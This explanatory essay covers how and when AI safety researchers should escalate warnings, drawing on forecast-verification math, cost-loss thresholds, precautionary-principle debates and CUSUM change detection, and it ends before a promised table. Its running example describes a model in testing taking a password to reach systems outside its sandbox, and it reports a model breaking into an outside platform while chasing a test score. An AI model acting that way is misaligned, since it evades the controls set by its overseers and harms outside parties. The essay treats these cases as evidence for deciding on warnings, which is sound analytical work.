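# When AI safety researchers should escalate warnings about fast-moving risks

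## What escalating a warning means, and why speed matters

Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes see signs of trouble before the people who could do something about it. They must then decide whom to tell, when, and how forcefully. A warning is a statement to people who could act that a harm may be coming. Escalation means moving a warning to a wider or more powerful audience, or attaching a larger demand to it. Storm forecasters and epidemiologists face the same decision, but they can learn from many past storms and epidemics, and there is no comparable record of AI disasters.

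Suppose a researcher at an AI company is testing a new model three weeks before its release. The model's task is to repair a broken program inside a sandbox, a computer environment sealed off from everything else. In 4 of 200 runs, it finds and uses a password for a system outside the sandbox. The engineers may have left the password where any program would come across it, or the instructions may have been vague about what was off limits. Training may have rewarded the model for high scores however it got them, in which case the same behaviour will turn up in other tasks. Or the model may have a general tendency to get around human controls. A misplaced password calls for a bug report, while a general tendency to evade control calls for stopping the release, and 200 runs are too few to tell which explanation is right.

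Real cases look much like this. In autumn 2026 METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure what it showed overall.

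### The steps

The researcher with the odd test result has roughly six options, in rising order.

1. Tell a manager, or the team that owns the test. This costs almost nothing, and these are the people who can rerun the test the same afternoon. The warning can also die there. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails in which staff at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing.
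2. Tell senior executives or the board, who can delay a release over the manager's head.
3. Tell an outside evaluator such as METR, which has no product to ship. Evaluators work inside companies by permission, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Going to an outsider without permission can end a career. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies.
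4. Tell a regulator, which may have the power to compel where an evaluator can only ask. Ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report violations of the law, and a frightening test result may violate none. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint in an open letter of June 2024, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recount.
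5. Tell the public. This reaches everyone who could act, along with anyone who might misuse the details, and nobody can take it back. One signatory of the 2024 letter, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had put nearly $2 million of equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.
6. Call for a halt to development, or resign. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public charge that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", a move that The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) describes as the start of a much wider argument among AI staff. Someone who resigns also gives up the access that produced the warning, and can't rerun the test.

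The order is only approximate, because the audience and the demand can grow separately. A researcher can ask a manager to cancel the release, which demands a lot of one person. Another can publish the four runs, note that nobody yet knows what they mean, and ask only that other laboratories try the same test.

### Four ways a warning can turn out

Weather services have kept score of their warnings for decades, and their method carries over. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, describe how the US National Weather Service sorts its cases by whether forecasters issued a warning and whether a tornado came. With "harm" in place of "tornado", and with the forecasters' "all clear" renamed, the scheme looks like this:

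| | The harm was on its way | The harm was not on its way |
|---|---|---|
| Someone warned in time | Hit | False alarm |
| Nobody warned in time | Miss | Correct silence |

A warning that arrives too late for anyone to use counts as a miss, however accurate it was.

The Weather Service computes two figures from these counts. The false alarm ratio is the number of false alarms divided by all warnings (hits plus false alarms). The probability of detection is the number of hits divided by all harmful events (hits plus misses). For tornadoes, the false alarm ratio was 74% over the five years before Trainor and colleagues wrote. Warning more often raises the probability of detection, but it usually raises the false alarm ratio too. A forecaster who warned every county every day would detect every tornado, but nearly all of the warnings would be false alarms. Anyone who issues warnings therefore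 needs a warning threshold, the probability of harm above which a warning is worth issuing.

In the tornado scheme, a warning can be checked afterwards because taking shelter doesn't affect the tornado. If the forecaster was right, the tornado leaves damage whether or not the farmer was in the cellar. AI researchers can't count on such evidence, because they usually warn in order to prevent the harm. Suppose the company in the example moves the password, retrains the model and releases it two months late, and nothing bad follows. This outcome could mean that the warning was a hit and the response worked, or that it was a false alarm.

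When preparation prevents a disaster, the warning can look exaggerated afterwards, which disaster planners call the preparedness paradox. Before 1 January 2000, programmers repaired a great deal of software that stored years as two digits. Little broke on the day, and many people later decided that the effort had been an overreaction.

Mistaking successful warnings for false alarms inflates the false alarm ratio. Suppose that six of ten warnings are groundless and four are sound, and that people act on three of the sound ones well enough to prevent the harm. The true false alarm ratio is 6 in 10, but anyone who counts only visible harms will put it at 9 in 10. A run of successful warnings could therefore, in principle, lead to the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to warnings because of earlier false alarms.

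Anyone whose prediction failed can also use this paradox as an excuse, by saying that the harm didn't happen because they warned people. That claim deserves belief only if they can explain how the harm would have happened and point to something people did that prevented it. The researcher in the example is well placed to support such a claim, because a colleague with saved copies of the original model and sandbox can run the test another ten thousand times to find out how bad the harm would have been.

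### Real, near, and worth saying now

People who disagree about escalation often confuse three questions that need separate answers: whether the danger is real, whether it is near, and whether warning about it now would help.

The warnings of November 2026 show how easily a disagreement about when a danger will arrive can be mistaken for one about whether it exists. Kokotajlo, who by then led a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, wrote that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the research that produces the next, more capable systems. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking personally, saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or topple the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked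 out. Should they be?* (2026) contrasted these statements with the more common view in the same small community, that such extreme risks are a few years away. Christiano and a colleague who expects trouble in 2030 agree that the danger is real, but an outsider who hears only their disagreement about the date may not realize that.

Evidence that a danger is real may not show when it will arrive. During an internal cybersecurity test in July 2026, an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was a warning shot, a limited incident that shows a larger danger is real. In this case, the danger was models that pursue a test score past the limits their designers intended. The incident is much weaker evidence about when, or whether, AI research will start to accelerate out of control.

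The November evidence conflicted on how near the risks were. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that development there was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. The same month, OpenAI released richer data on its own research. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI, using a similar measure, found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress.

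Whether a warning would help now depends on who hears it and what they can still do. A danger ten years off can justify a warning today if the remedy is a treaty that takes nine years to negotiate. A public campaign may not be justified for a danger six weeks off if the only people who can act in time are a dozen engineers who already know. Some researchers delay or soften a warning so that a later one will do more good. This is strategic caution, and someone can practice it while fully believing that the danger is real and near. How near a danger is can also change who should be warned. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that events now often move too fast to wait for governments to legislate, so staff, journalists and outside experts should put pressure on the companies directly. The argument is good if the fast timetable is right, but on a slower one it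 could lead people to neglect legislation that would have arrived in time.

### What "fast-moving" means

Four periods matter in deciding when to warn. The detection delay runs from when a danger begins to grow to when the evidence is strong enough to warn. The response lag runs from the warning to when protective measures take effect. Both must end before the point of no return, after which a response can no longer prevent the harm. Lead time is the period between the warning and the harm itself. Doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to double. A danger is fast-moving when the quantity driving it grows a lot over the detection delay and response lag combined. The same danger can therefore be fast-moving for a parliament but not for an engineering team, which can usually respond sooner.

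The best-known measure of speed in AI is METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. In March 2025 the best figure was 59 minutes, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

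By November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. (Going from 59 minutes to 27 hours in 20 months works out at a doubling every 4.2 months, but the two figures come from different sets of tasks, so the comparison is rough.)

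Shortening the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 raises growth over a year from a little over threefold to tenfold. Suppose a company needs three months to be sure of a worrying trend and six more to put safeguards in place. Over those nine months, the quantity grows about two and a half times at the slower pace and nearly six times at the faster one. In 2025 METR expected models to reach a horizon of one working month, 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. At the newer pace, starting from 27 hours, they would reach it around September 2027.

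All of this measures ability, not danger. The horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it would take a person, not how long an AI can run unsupervised. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a person's daily job. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Harm also requires a model that misbehaves or a person who misuses it, and safeguards that fail. The researcher in the example can infer from a longer horizon how much a model could do with a stolen password, but not whether it would steal one.

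The measure is also becoming less reliable as the figures rise. In May 2026 METR added a notice that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, which is why the November figure needed harder tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's range for one February 2026 model ran from 5 hours to 66. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, those two figures are more than a year of progress apart.

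Agents also do worse on real work than on test tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents succeeded on 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026. That was double the 23% of March, but it means agents succeed about half the time on tasks that take humans a few hours, far below 27 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam used a stricter threshold of 80% success and found that agents met it only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times the OpenAI figure. If performance on real work improved at the benchmark's pace, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of only about 18 months. Naam argues that real work is improving more slowly, because the task length that OpenAI's agents could handle at 80% success grew far less between June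 and October than the chart would predict.

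## How likely a danger must be before warning pays

The researcher with the four odd test runs will have to decide before the evidence is complete, whichever estimate of AI's pace is right. The decision depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, what a response would cost, and how much of the harm it would prevent. Weather forecasters combine these quantities in a simple rule called the cost-loss model, which *Predictability and economic value* traces to the meteorologist Anders Ångström's work in 1922.

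Let p be the probability of the harm if nobody responds, L the loss if it comes, C the cost of responding, and e the share of the loss that the response averts. If nobody warns, the expected loss is pL. If someone warns and people respond, they pay C for certain and still face the part of the loss that the response can't avert, so they expect to lose C + p(1 − e)L. Warning is the better choice when the second figure is smaller than the first, which happens when

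p > C/(eL)

The right-hand side is the warning threshold. Suppose the harm would cost 100 times as much as the response, so L = 100 and C = 1. If the response prevents all the harm (e = 1), the threshold is 1%. If it prevents only a fifth of it (e = 0.2), the threshold is 5%.

One danger can have several thresholds, because each demand has a different cost and effect. Suppose the model in the example might go on to break into customers' systems and do $1 billion of damage. Delaying the release for two months to retrain it costs $20 million and would avert half the damage, so the threshold for demanding a delay is 4%. Having two engineers search the sandbox for stray passwords costs $20,000 and might avert a tenth of the damage, so the threshold for requesting a search is 0.02%. A researcher who believes the probability is 1% should ask for the search but not yet for the delay. Lateness also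 raises the threshold. If customers have already had the model for a month, withdrawing it might cost the same $20 million but avert only a twentieth of the damage, making the threshold 40%.

The rule assumes that people respond. If only a fraction q of them do, the downside and the benefit of the response shrink in the same proportion, so the threshold doesn't change. But speaking up can have a downside of its own, K, even if everyone ignores the warning, such as a lost job or the publication of details that attackers can use. The threshold then becomes C/(eL) + K/(qeL). With C = 1, L = 100, e = 0.2, K = 0.5 and q = 0.25, including K raises the threshold from 5% to 15%. Expecting nobody to listen is therefore a reason to stay silent only to the extent that speaking up itself does harm.

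### How many false alarms are worth it

A low threshold means many false alarms. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) uses this to explain why the human body so often overreacts. Panic, vomiting and coughing do little harm compared with the dangers they protect against, so natural selection should have made them go off at slight signs of trouble, just as people make smoke detectors sensitive enough to go off at burnt toast. If fleeing from a noise uses 100 calories and a lion attack does harm equal to losing 10,000, an animal should flee whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 1%. At that threshold, 99 of every 100 flights are false alarms, although the animal's alarm system is working perfectly. In a more extreme example from Nesse's *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, an attack does 1,000 times as much harm as fleeing, and 999 of every 1,000 flights can be needless.

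Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, made the same argument about warnings, using the fable of the boy who cried wolf. If losing the flock is a hundred times worse than turning out for nothing, up to 99 false alarms are worth it to stop one attack. Grace was objecting to the habit of treating a single unfulfilled warning as a disgrace. Someone who warns of a 5% danger, and is right about the 5%, will see nothing happen 19 times out of 20. (This also gives cover to people who are merely wrong, which is why Grace wants to score warners over many predictions.)

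The figure of 99 assumes that the villagers save every sheep. In general, the number of false alarms worth bearing for each real attack is eL/C − 1, so if the villagers save only a fifth of the sheep the wolf would have taken (e = 0.2), the number falls to 19. Ninety-nine is also a maximum, because at that rate the village loses as much by running up the hill as it saves in sheep. A good lookout will usually raise fewer false alarms, because some signs of a wolf are much stronger than the weakest one that justifies a shout. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) considers the case where forecasts of every probability from 0 to 100% are equally common. If a lookout then warned whenever the probability was at least 1%, slightly less than half of the warnings would be false alarms. The share approaches 99% only when nearly all the evidence is weak.

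Repeated alarms complicate the decision further. *The erroneous signals of detection theory* (Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues, 2017) models an animal that uses one unit of energy in each period and gains two if it feeds. It starves at zero, reproduces at ten, and dies if it feeds while a predator is there. In this model, animals should flee less readily where predators are more common, contrary to the usual theory, because an animal that runs from every rustle in a dangerous place will starve, and the danger will be just as great when it comes back to feed. The usual prediction holds if fleeing doesn't drain the animal's reserves. Animals should also flee readily if the danger is likely to pass soon.

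Both conditions matter for a small safety team. If each alarm takes a week from the same five engineers, C grows with every alarm and is far higher by the twentieth, because later alarms displace more important work. A pause is also worth less if the company will face the same danger with no better defences when the pause ends.

### How strong the evidence has to be

So far p has been the probability of danger after a researcher has considered all the evidence. It is often easier to start with how common such dangers are and then work out how much new evidence should change the probability. Signal detection theory, which engineers use to separate signals from noise, provides the method.

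The key quantity is the likelihood ratio: the probability of seeing this evidence if the danger is real, divided by the probability of seeing it if all is well. Multiplying the earlier odds of danger, p/(1 − p), by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. The cost-loss rule, restated in odds, calls for a warning when the new odds exceed C/(eL − C). Put together, with p now meaning the probability before the evidence came in, the criterion is to warn when

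likelihood ratio > ((1 − p)/p) × C/(eL − C)

Suppose that one model in a thousand has a general tendency to evade human controls, and that a response would cost 1 and avert a loss of 100. The threshold is then 999 × 1/99, or about 10. The researcher should warn if a dangerous model is at least about ten times as likely as a safe one to produce the evidence.

Suppose 60% of dangerous models would use the stray password as often as this one did, and 6% of harmless models would too, because engineers often leave passwords lying about. The likelihood ratio is then 10, which raises the probability of danger from 0.1% to about 1%. At that level, the case for warning is borderline. A second test with the same ratio would raise the probability to about 9%, but only if its result is independent of the first. Another 200 runs in the same sandbox, with the password in the same place, would mostly confirm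 that this model uses this password. Testing the model in a different sandbox with a different temptation would be much more informative.

The same criterion applies to a whole warning system. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, compared a system's probability of detection with the share of harmless occasions on which it warns. The ratio of the first to the second must exceed the right-hand side above, or people would lose less on average by never responding. The required ratio rises quickly as dangers become rarer. If p is one in ten thousand instead of one in a thousand, the evidence has to be about 100 times as likely when there is danger as when there isn't. As events become more extreme, forecasts also tend to miss a larger share of them. Stephenson found that in that limit, a system has to warn much less often than the events occur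 to beat doing nothing.

Stephenson's result and Nesse's seem to conflict because they start from different assumptions. Nesse supposed that the animal can tell a noise with a 1% chance of meaning danger from one with a 0.1% chance. Stephenson's result applies when such signs have become nearly useless.

Both the rule and the criterion minimise the average loss, but people may care more about avoiding the worst outcomes. Stephenson simulated a month of daily forecasts for a hazard that strikes on one day in thirty and causes a loss ten times the cost of protection. The average loss was lowest when the system warned on 8% of harmless days, but total losses in the bad months were lowest when it warned on 23% of harmless days. Someone who wants above all to avoid ruin should therefore accept nearly three times as many needless warnings and a somewhat higher average loss. That result comes from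 many repeated, independent events. Losses from a catastrophe that can happen only once can't average out over many months, which if anything strengthens the case for considering more than the average.

### When the listeners bear the cost

One reply to Grace is that, in the fable, the shepherd boy who shouts and the villagers who run may have different amounts to lose. For the shepherd, a wolf attack might be 100 times as bad as spending an evening on the hill, so his threshold for calling for help is a 1% chance of a wolf. For neighbours with fewer sheep, an attack might be only 10 times as bad, so their threshold for coming is 10%. At a 3% chance, the shepherd wants everyone to come, but a neighbour who comes gives up one evening to prevent an expected loss equal to only 0.3 evenings. By the twentieth false alarm the neighbours have good reason to stay at home, and they will do so even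 when there is a wolf.

The threshold depends on whose losses count. Suppose a shepherd stands to lose 100, nine neighbours stand to lose 10 each, and turning out costs each person 1. The village as a whole pays 10 to protect 190, so its threshold is about 5.3%. At a 7% chance of a wolf, turning out is worth it for the village, but each neighbour loses 0.3 on average. The shepherd gains 6 on average and could cover the neighbours' combined loss of 2.7. Below 5.3%, no such payment could make everyone better off, so the shepherd would be asking too much of the neighbours.

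AI companies are often in the neighbours' position. Suppose the company would bear $200 million of the $1 billion of damage in the example, and outsiders the rest. The two-month delay still costs $20 million and averts half the damage. The threshold is 4% when everyone's losses are counted (or somewhat more, if customers suffer from the wait), but 20% when only the company's are. At a probability of 10%, a manager who considers only the company's losses will therefore reject a delay that is worthwhile for society as a whole, and better evidence may not change the manager's mind. This is a reason to take the warning to someone responsible for protecting outsiders, such as a regulator.

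An audience can also stop responding to warnings while responding is still worthwhile. The meteorologists Roulston and Smith illustrated this with the boy who cried wolf. They assumed that calling out six villagers for an hour costs $60, at $10 each, and that a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, a loss of $600. Responding is then worthwhile if the chance of a wolf is at least 10%, so up to nine cries in ten could be false, yet the villagers gave up after two or three. Roulston and Smith then modelled an audience that is less willing to respond when warnings are less certain. In the simplest version, the percentage of people who respond equals the probability threshold for issuing a warning, so 60% respond if forecasters warn only at 60% or above, and 30% respond if they warn at 30%. When responding costs very little relative to the potential loss, the best threshold in this version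 is about 58%, whereas the ordinary rule of dividing cost by loss would put it close to zero. At the time, the UK's Met Office used a 60% threshold for its early warnings of severe weather.

This is a large correction, but it depends on a curve that Roulston and Smith assumed. How much trust real audiences lose would have to be measured. Even within the model, raising the warning threshold cuts expected costs by less than 5% when the event is rare and the audience is very intolerant of false alarms. Such an audience acts only on near-certain forecasts, and rare events are hardly ever forecast with near certainty. Warnings about AI catastrophes may well meet both conditions.

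Roulston and Smith preferred that forecasters state a probability and let listeners decide. A boy who only shouts "wolf!" has to guess how much responding would disrupt each listener and how many false alarms they will tolerate. If he says the chance of a wolf is about 3%, the shepherd can run while the neighbours stay at home, and nobody can fairly call the boy a liar if no wolf comes.

### Tiny chances of enormous harm

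The threshold C/(eL) shrinks as L grows, and some people think this refutes the whole approach. If a response would do as much damage as the loss of 8,000 lives but would prevent the death of all 8 billion people, the threshold is one in a million. Counting future generations makes it far lower. Almost any story about the end of the world would then justify an alarm. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, a name that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined.

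Beckstead and Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. Reckless theories recommend giving up any sure good for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something enormous. Timid theories allow people to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Any theory that is neither must deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Ignoring every probability below some cutoff is also unattractive, because the verdict would depend on whether someone counted hazards one by one or together. A thousand separate one-in-a-million hazards add up to about a one-in-a-thousand chance.

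In practice, though, there are good reasons not to warn about every tiny probability. One is that the response may itself carry a small chance of disaster. Let d be the probability that responding causes a harm as large as the one it is meant to prevent. The response is worth it only if ep > d + C/L. As L grows, C/L approaches zero while d stays the same, so for very large harms the decision depends on whether the response prevents more danger than it creates. If halting the most careful AI company would let a careless rival take the lead, d might easily be one in a hundred thousand. That would outweigh a one-in-a-million danger no matter how many lives were at stake.

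Other alarms compete for the same resources. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, imagined a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with many lesser hazards, some of them 90% likely. If it spends whatever it takes to remove one of the catastrophes, it may have nothing left for the rest. Researchers who warn of a danger therefore have to show that money spent on it would avert more harm than the same money spent on its rivals. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), which discusses the risks of physics experiments, similarly suggests putting a lower bound on the probability and an upper bound on the impact, and looking for other hypotheses that score as high. A danger can pass this test; the paper's author thought the risks it discusses might justify research even if they were a thousand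 times less likely than the author's own estimate.

Small estimates are also unreliable. Hardly anyone has evidence that an unprecedented event has a chance of one in a million rather than one in a billion, yet the rule makes the first a thousand times more pressing. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, extends this criticism to AI extinction forecasts in general. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01%, for the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to between 10% and 25%, for the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and notes that there is no close historical analogy to check them against. But someone who thinks nobody can estimate the risk also has no basis for saying that it is too small to act on.

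Most people who have studied AI do not think the probability that it will destroy humanity is tiny. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the answers of AI models with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The researchers' median estimate was 5% and their mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. This disagreement matters less when a safeguard is worth having even at a low probability. If the threshold is 0.1%, nearly everyone except those who answered close to zero should support the safeguard, but if it is 5%, the median researcher is undecided. However, a 5% chance that AI will one day destroy humanity doesn't make it 5% likely that next month's release will, so a warning about that release needs evidence about the release itself.

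### Better safe than sorry

Governments have long had another answer to uncertain dangers, the precautionary principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sums it up as "better safe than sorry" and attributes part of its appeal to cases such as asbestos, where regulators waited for proof until it was too late to prevent much of the harm. Governments adopted a weak form in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious damage. The Wingspread Declaration, issued by a group of scientists, officials and activists in 1998, goes further by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the risky activity.

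The best-known critic, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong form "leads in no direction at all", because regulation, inaction and everything in between carry risks of their own. Strict rules on genetically modified crops might prevent some unknown harm but might also deprive very poor people of cheap food. Applied consistently, the principle would forbid both the crops and the rules. In Sunstein's view, people overlook this because they picture the bad outcome without asking how probable it is, and because they notice the dangers of a new technology more readily than those of restricting it. In terms of the cost-loss rule, the strong principle leaves out C and gives little weight to p.

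Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* describes a dilemma for defenders of the precautionary principle. The weak form seems trivial, since no reasonable person demands certainty before taking care, and the strong form seems incoherent. The triviality objection is the weaker of the two. Regulators in effect waited for proof about asbestos, and anyone who thinks a single unfulfilled warning discredits the warner is asking for something close to certainty.

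The objection that the principle is incoherent is harder to answer. Some defenders would apply the principle only to threats that meet a minimum standard of evidence, but Steel points out that the harms of the precaution may meet it too. Steel's solution is proportionality. According to the review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this means that a version of the principle must not forbid the precaution it recommends and must prefer cheaper precautions to more expensive ones. The reviewer objected that Steel never says what counts as a catastrophe. Steel treats severe harm to many millions of people from climate change as catastrophic, but not a loss of 1% to 3.5% of world output from a carbon tax, and gives no general way to compare the two.

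The philosopher Stephen Gardiner instead limited the principle to special cases. He imagines a choice between two gambles with unknown odds. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. Nearly everyone would take the second. Gardiner thinks it makes sense to choose the option with the least bad worst case when nobody can estimate the probabilities, the worst case is both realistic and unacceptable, and people care little about what they give up. Steel and Sunstein both reply that these conditions make the decision easy, while real precautions tend to require giving up a lot. Sunstein adds that removing every worst case from AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. An article in Lawfare nevertheless calls AI a prime example of a technology for which regulators should focus on avoiding the worst case.

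By 2024 Sunstein had come close to this position. He concluded that strong protective measures are reasonable when a catastrophe is a genuine possibility, its probability is unknown, and it would be imprudent to wait and learn more. The two sides differ mainly over the downsides of a given precaution, which vary enormously from one warning to another. The charge of incoherence hardly applies to a researcher who asks for another week of tests, because it is hard to think of a plausible way for a week of tests to cause a catastrophe. A researcher who calls for a worldwide halt has to consider the medicines it would delay and the developers who would ignore it, and can't weigh these without some estimate of how likely the danger is.

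## Detecting a change early enough to act on it

In practice, evidence arrives gradually, and every month the researcher has to choose between warning now and waiting to learn more. The calculations so far treated the evidence as if it arrived all at once. Suppose the company logs every time one of its AI agents uses a password that nobody gave it, and normally sees about one such incident a month. Then the company starts using a newly trained model, and the true rate doubles to two a month. One month with two incidents would be weak evidence of a change, because a rate of one a month produces two or more about a quarter of the time.

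Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, describe the aim as detecting a change as soon as possible while keeping false alarms, meaning those raised before anything has changed, to an agreed level. The earliest method came from factories, where Walter Shewhart plotted measurements on a chart and raised an alarm when the latest one fell outside set limits. Shewhart's chart ignored earlier measurements, so it could be very slow to detect a small but lasting change. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from successive measurements instead.

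### Adding up the evidence

Page's procedure is known as CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. For the password log it works like this:

1. Decide what "normal" and "changed" would look like. Here they are one incident a month and two.
2. At the end of each month, work out the likelihood ratio for that month's count, comparing the changed rate with the normal one. Take its natural logarithm, so that evidence for a change is positive, evidence against it is negative, and the months can be added together. In this example the result is 0.693 times the number of incidents, minus 1. A month with no incidents scores −1, one incident scores −0.31, two score 0.39 and three score 1.08.
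3. Add the score to a running total. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise the alarm when the total reaches a threshold, b.

The reset matters because the change could come at any time. Without it, the total would fall to about −7.4 after two normal years. If the rate then doubled, the total would take another 19 months on average to climb back to zero.

CUSUM requires no assumption about when the change is likely to come. The mathematician Albert Shiryaev, working in the early 1960s, assumed that the change has a fixed chance, ρ, of happening in each period. Shiryaev's procedure tracks p, the probability that it has already happened. Each month the researcher first raises p to p + (1 − p)ρ, because the change may have come since the last look. The researcher then multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio for the month's count, and warns once p reaches a chosen level.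 That level depends on how many months of undetected danger would be as bad as one false alarm.

The table shows the results of both procedures on the same ten months of invented data. The true rate doubles at the start of June, and ρ is 2% a month.

| Month | Incidents | CUSUM total | Shiryaev's probability of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1 | 0 | 1% |
| February | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| March | 2 | 0.39 | 5% |
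| April | 1 | 0.08 | 5% |
| May | 0 | 0 | 3% |
| June | 3 | 1.08 | 12% |
| July | 1 | 0.77 | 11% |
| August | 2 | 1.16 | 18% |
| September | 2 | 1.55 | 26% |
| October | 3 | 2.62 | 53% |

A CUSUM threshold of 2.5 would have raised the alarm in October, the fifth month after the change. Under Shiryaev's procedure, a researcher willing to warn once the probability of a change reached 10% would have warned in June, while a 4% threshold would have led to a false alarm in March. The last column gives the probability that the incident rate has changed. To use it in the cost-loss rule, the researcher has to multiply it by the chance that such a change leads to serious harm. If that chance is one in five, October's 53% becomes about 11%.

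Shiryaev's procedure has the shortest average delay of any procedure with the same probability of a false alarm. CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay of any procedure with the same average time between false alarms, as Moustakides proved in 1986. His proof applies when the observations are independent and their distributions before and after the change are known (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009, *Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*).

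In Shiryaev's version, a warning can also depend heavily on what the researcher believed beforehand. When the observations are nearly uninformative, the best procedure is close to picking a date in advance. If ρ is 10% a month and the researcher wants to be 80% sure before warning, that date is 16 months away, almost regardless of what the log contains. People who expect a danger to begin very soon may therefore be reasonable to warn on weak evidence, but their warning gives colleagues who don't share that expectation little reason to change their minds.

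### The price of certainty

Two approximations describe the effects of choosing a CUSUM threshold b. The first is that the average time to a false alarm is at least e^b months. CUSUM is equivalent to starting a new test every month and raising the alarm when the evidence in any test is e^b times more probable under a change than under no change. If nothing has changed, each test has at most a 1 in e^b chance of ever reaching that level.

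The second approximation is that the detection delay is about b/D, where D is the average score of an observation after the change. D, also called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much information each observation carries. At two incidents a month, D is 2 × 0.693 − 1, or about 0.386.

If the company will accept one false alarm every ten years, e^b is 120 months, b is 4.79, and the delay is about 12.4 months. If it will accept one a year, b is 2.48 and the delay is about 6.4 months. Accepting ten times as many false alarms therefore shortens the delay by about six months.

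These figures are rough, especially for low thresholds. Veeravalli and Banerjee compared a more refined formula for Shiryaev's procedure with simulations. When about one alarm in eight was false, the formula predicted a delay of 10.3 observations, but the simulated delay was 6.9. When false alarms were extremely rare, the formula predicted 30.2 and the simulated delay was 27.6. The e^b rule is also conservative, because it gives only a minimum time between false alarms.

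The delay depends much more on D than on the tolerance for false alarms. If incidents rose from one a month to four, D would be 2.55, and detection would take only about two months even with the strict threshold. If they rose from 1 to 1.2 a month, D would be 0.019, and detection with the strict threshold would take 21 years. Veeravalli and Banerjee give an example in which the average increases by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too small a change to see on a plot of the data. Shiryaev's procedure took about 500 further observations to detect it.

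Checking the log weekly instead of monthly hardly helps, because each week adds only about a quarter as much information. Pooling logs from several companies helps much more. If ten companies with similar incident rates use the same new model and combine their records, D becomes ten times larger, and the delay at the strict threshold falls from 12.4 months to about five weeks. A researcher who isn't yet sure enough to ask for a release to be postponed could ask other laboratories for their incident counts.

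The danger may grow during the delay. If it doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates AI time horizons do, it would grow about 11-fold during the 12.4-month delay and about 3.4-fold during the 6.4-month one. With these numbers, the growth is close to the square root of the number of months between false alarms, so the company would have to accept four times as many false alarms to halve the danger's growth before anyone notices.

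### Counting back from the harm

Detection is only the first delay. If a danger doubles every d months and the response lag is R months, someone has to warn before the danger reaches

1/2^(R/d)

of the level at which it does serious harm. The table gives this share for several response lags, at METR's recent doubling time and at the older one of seven months.

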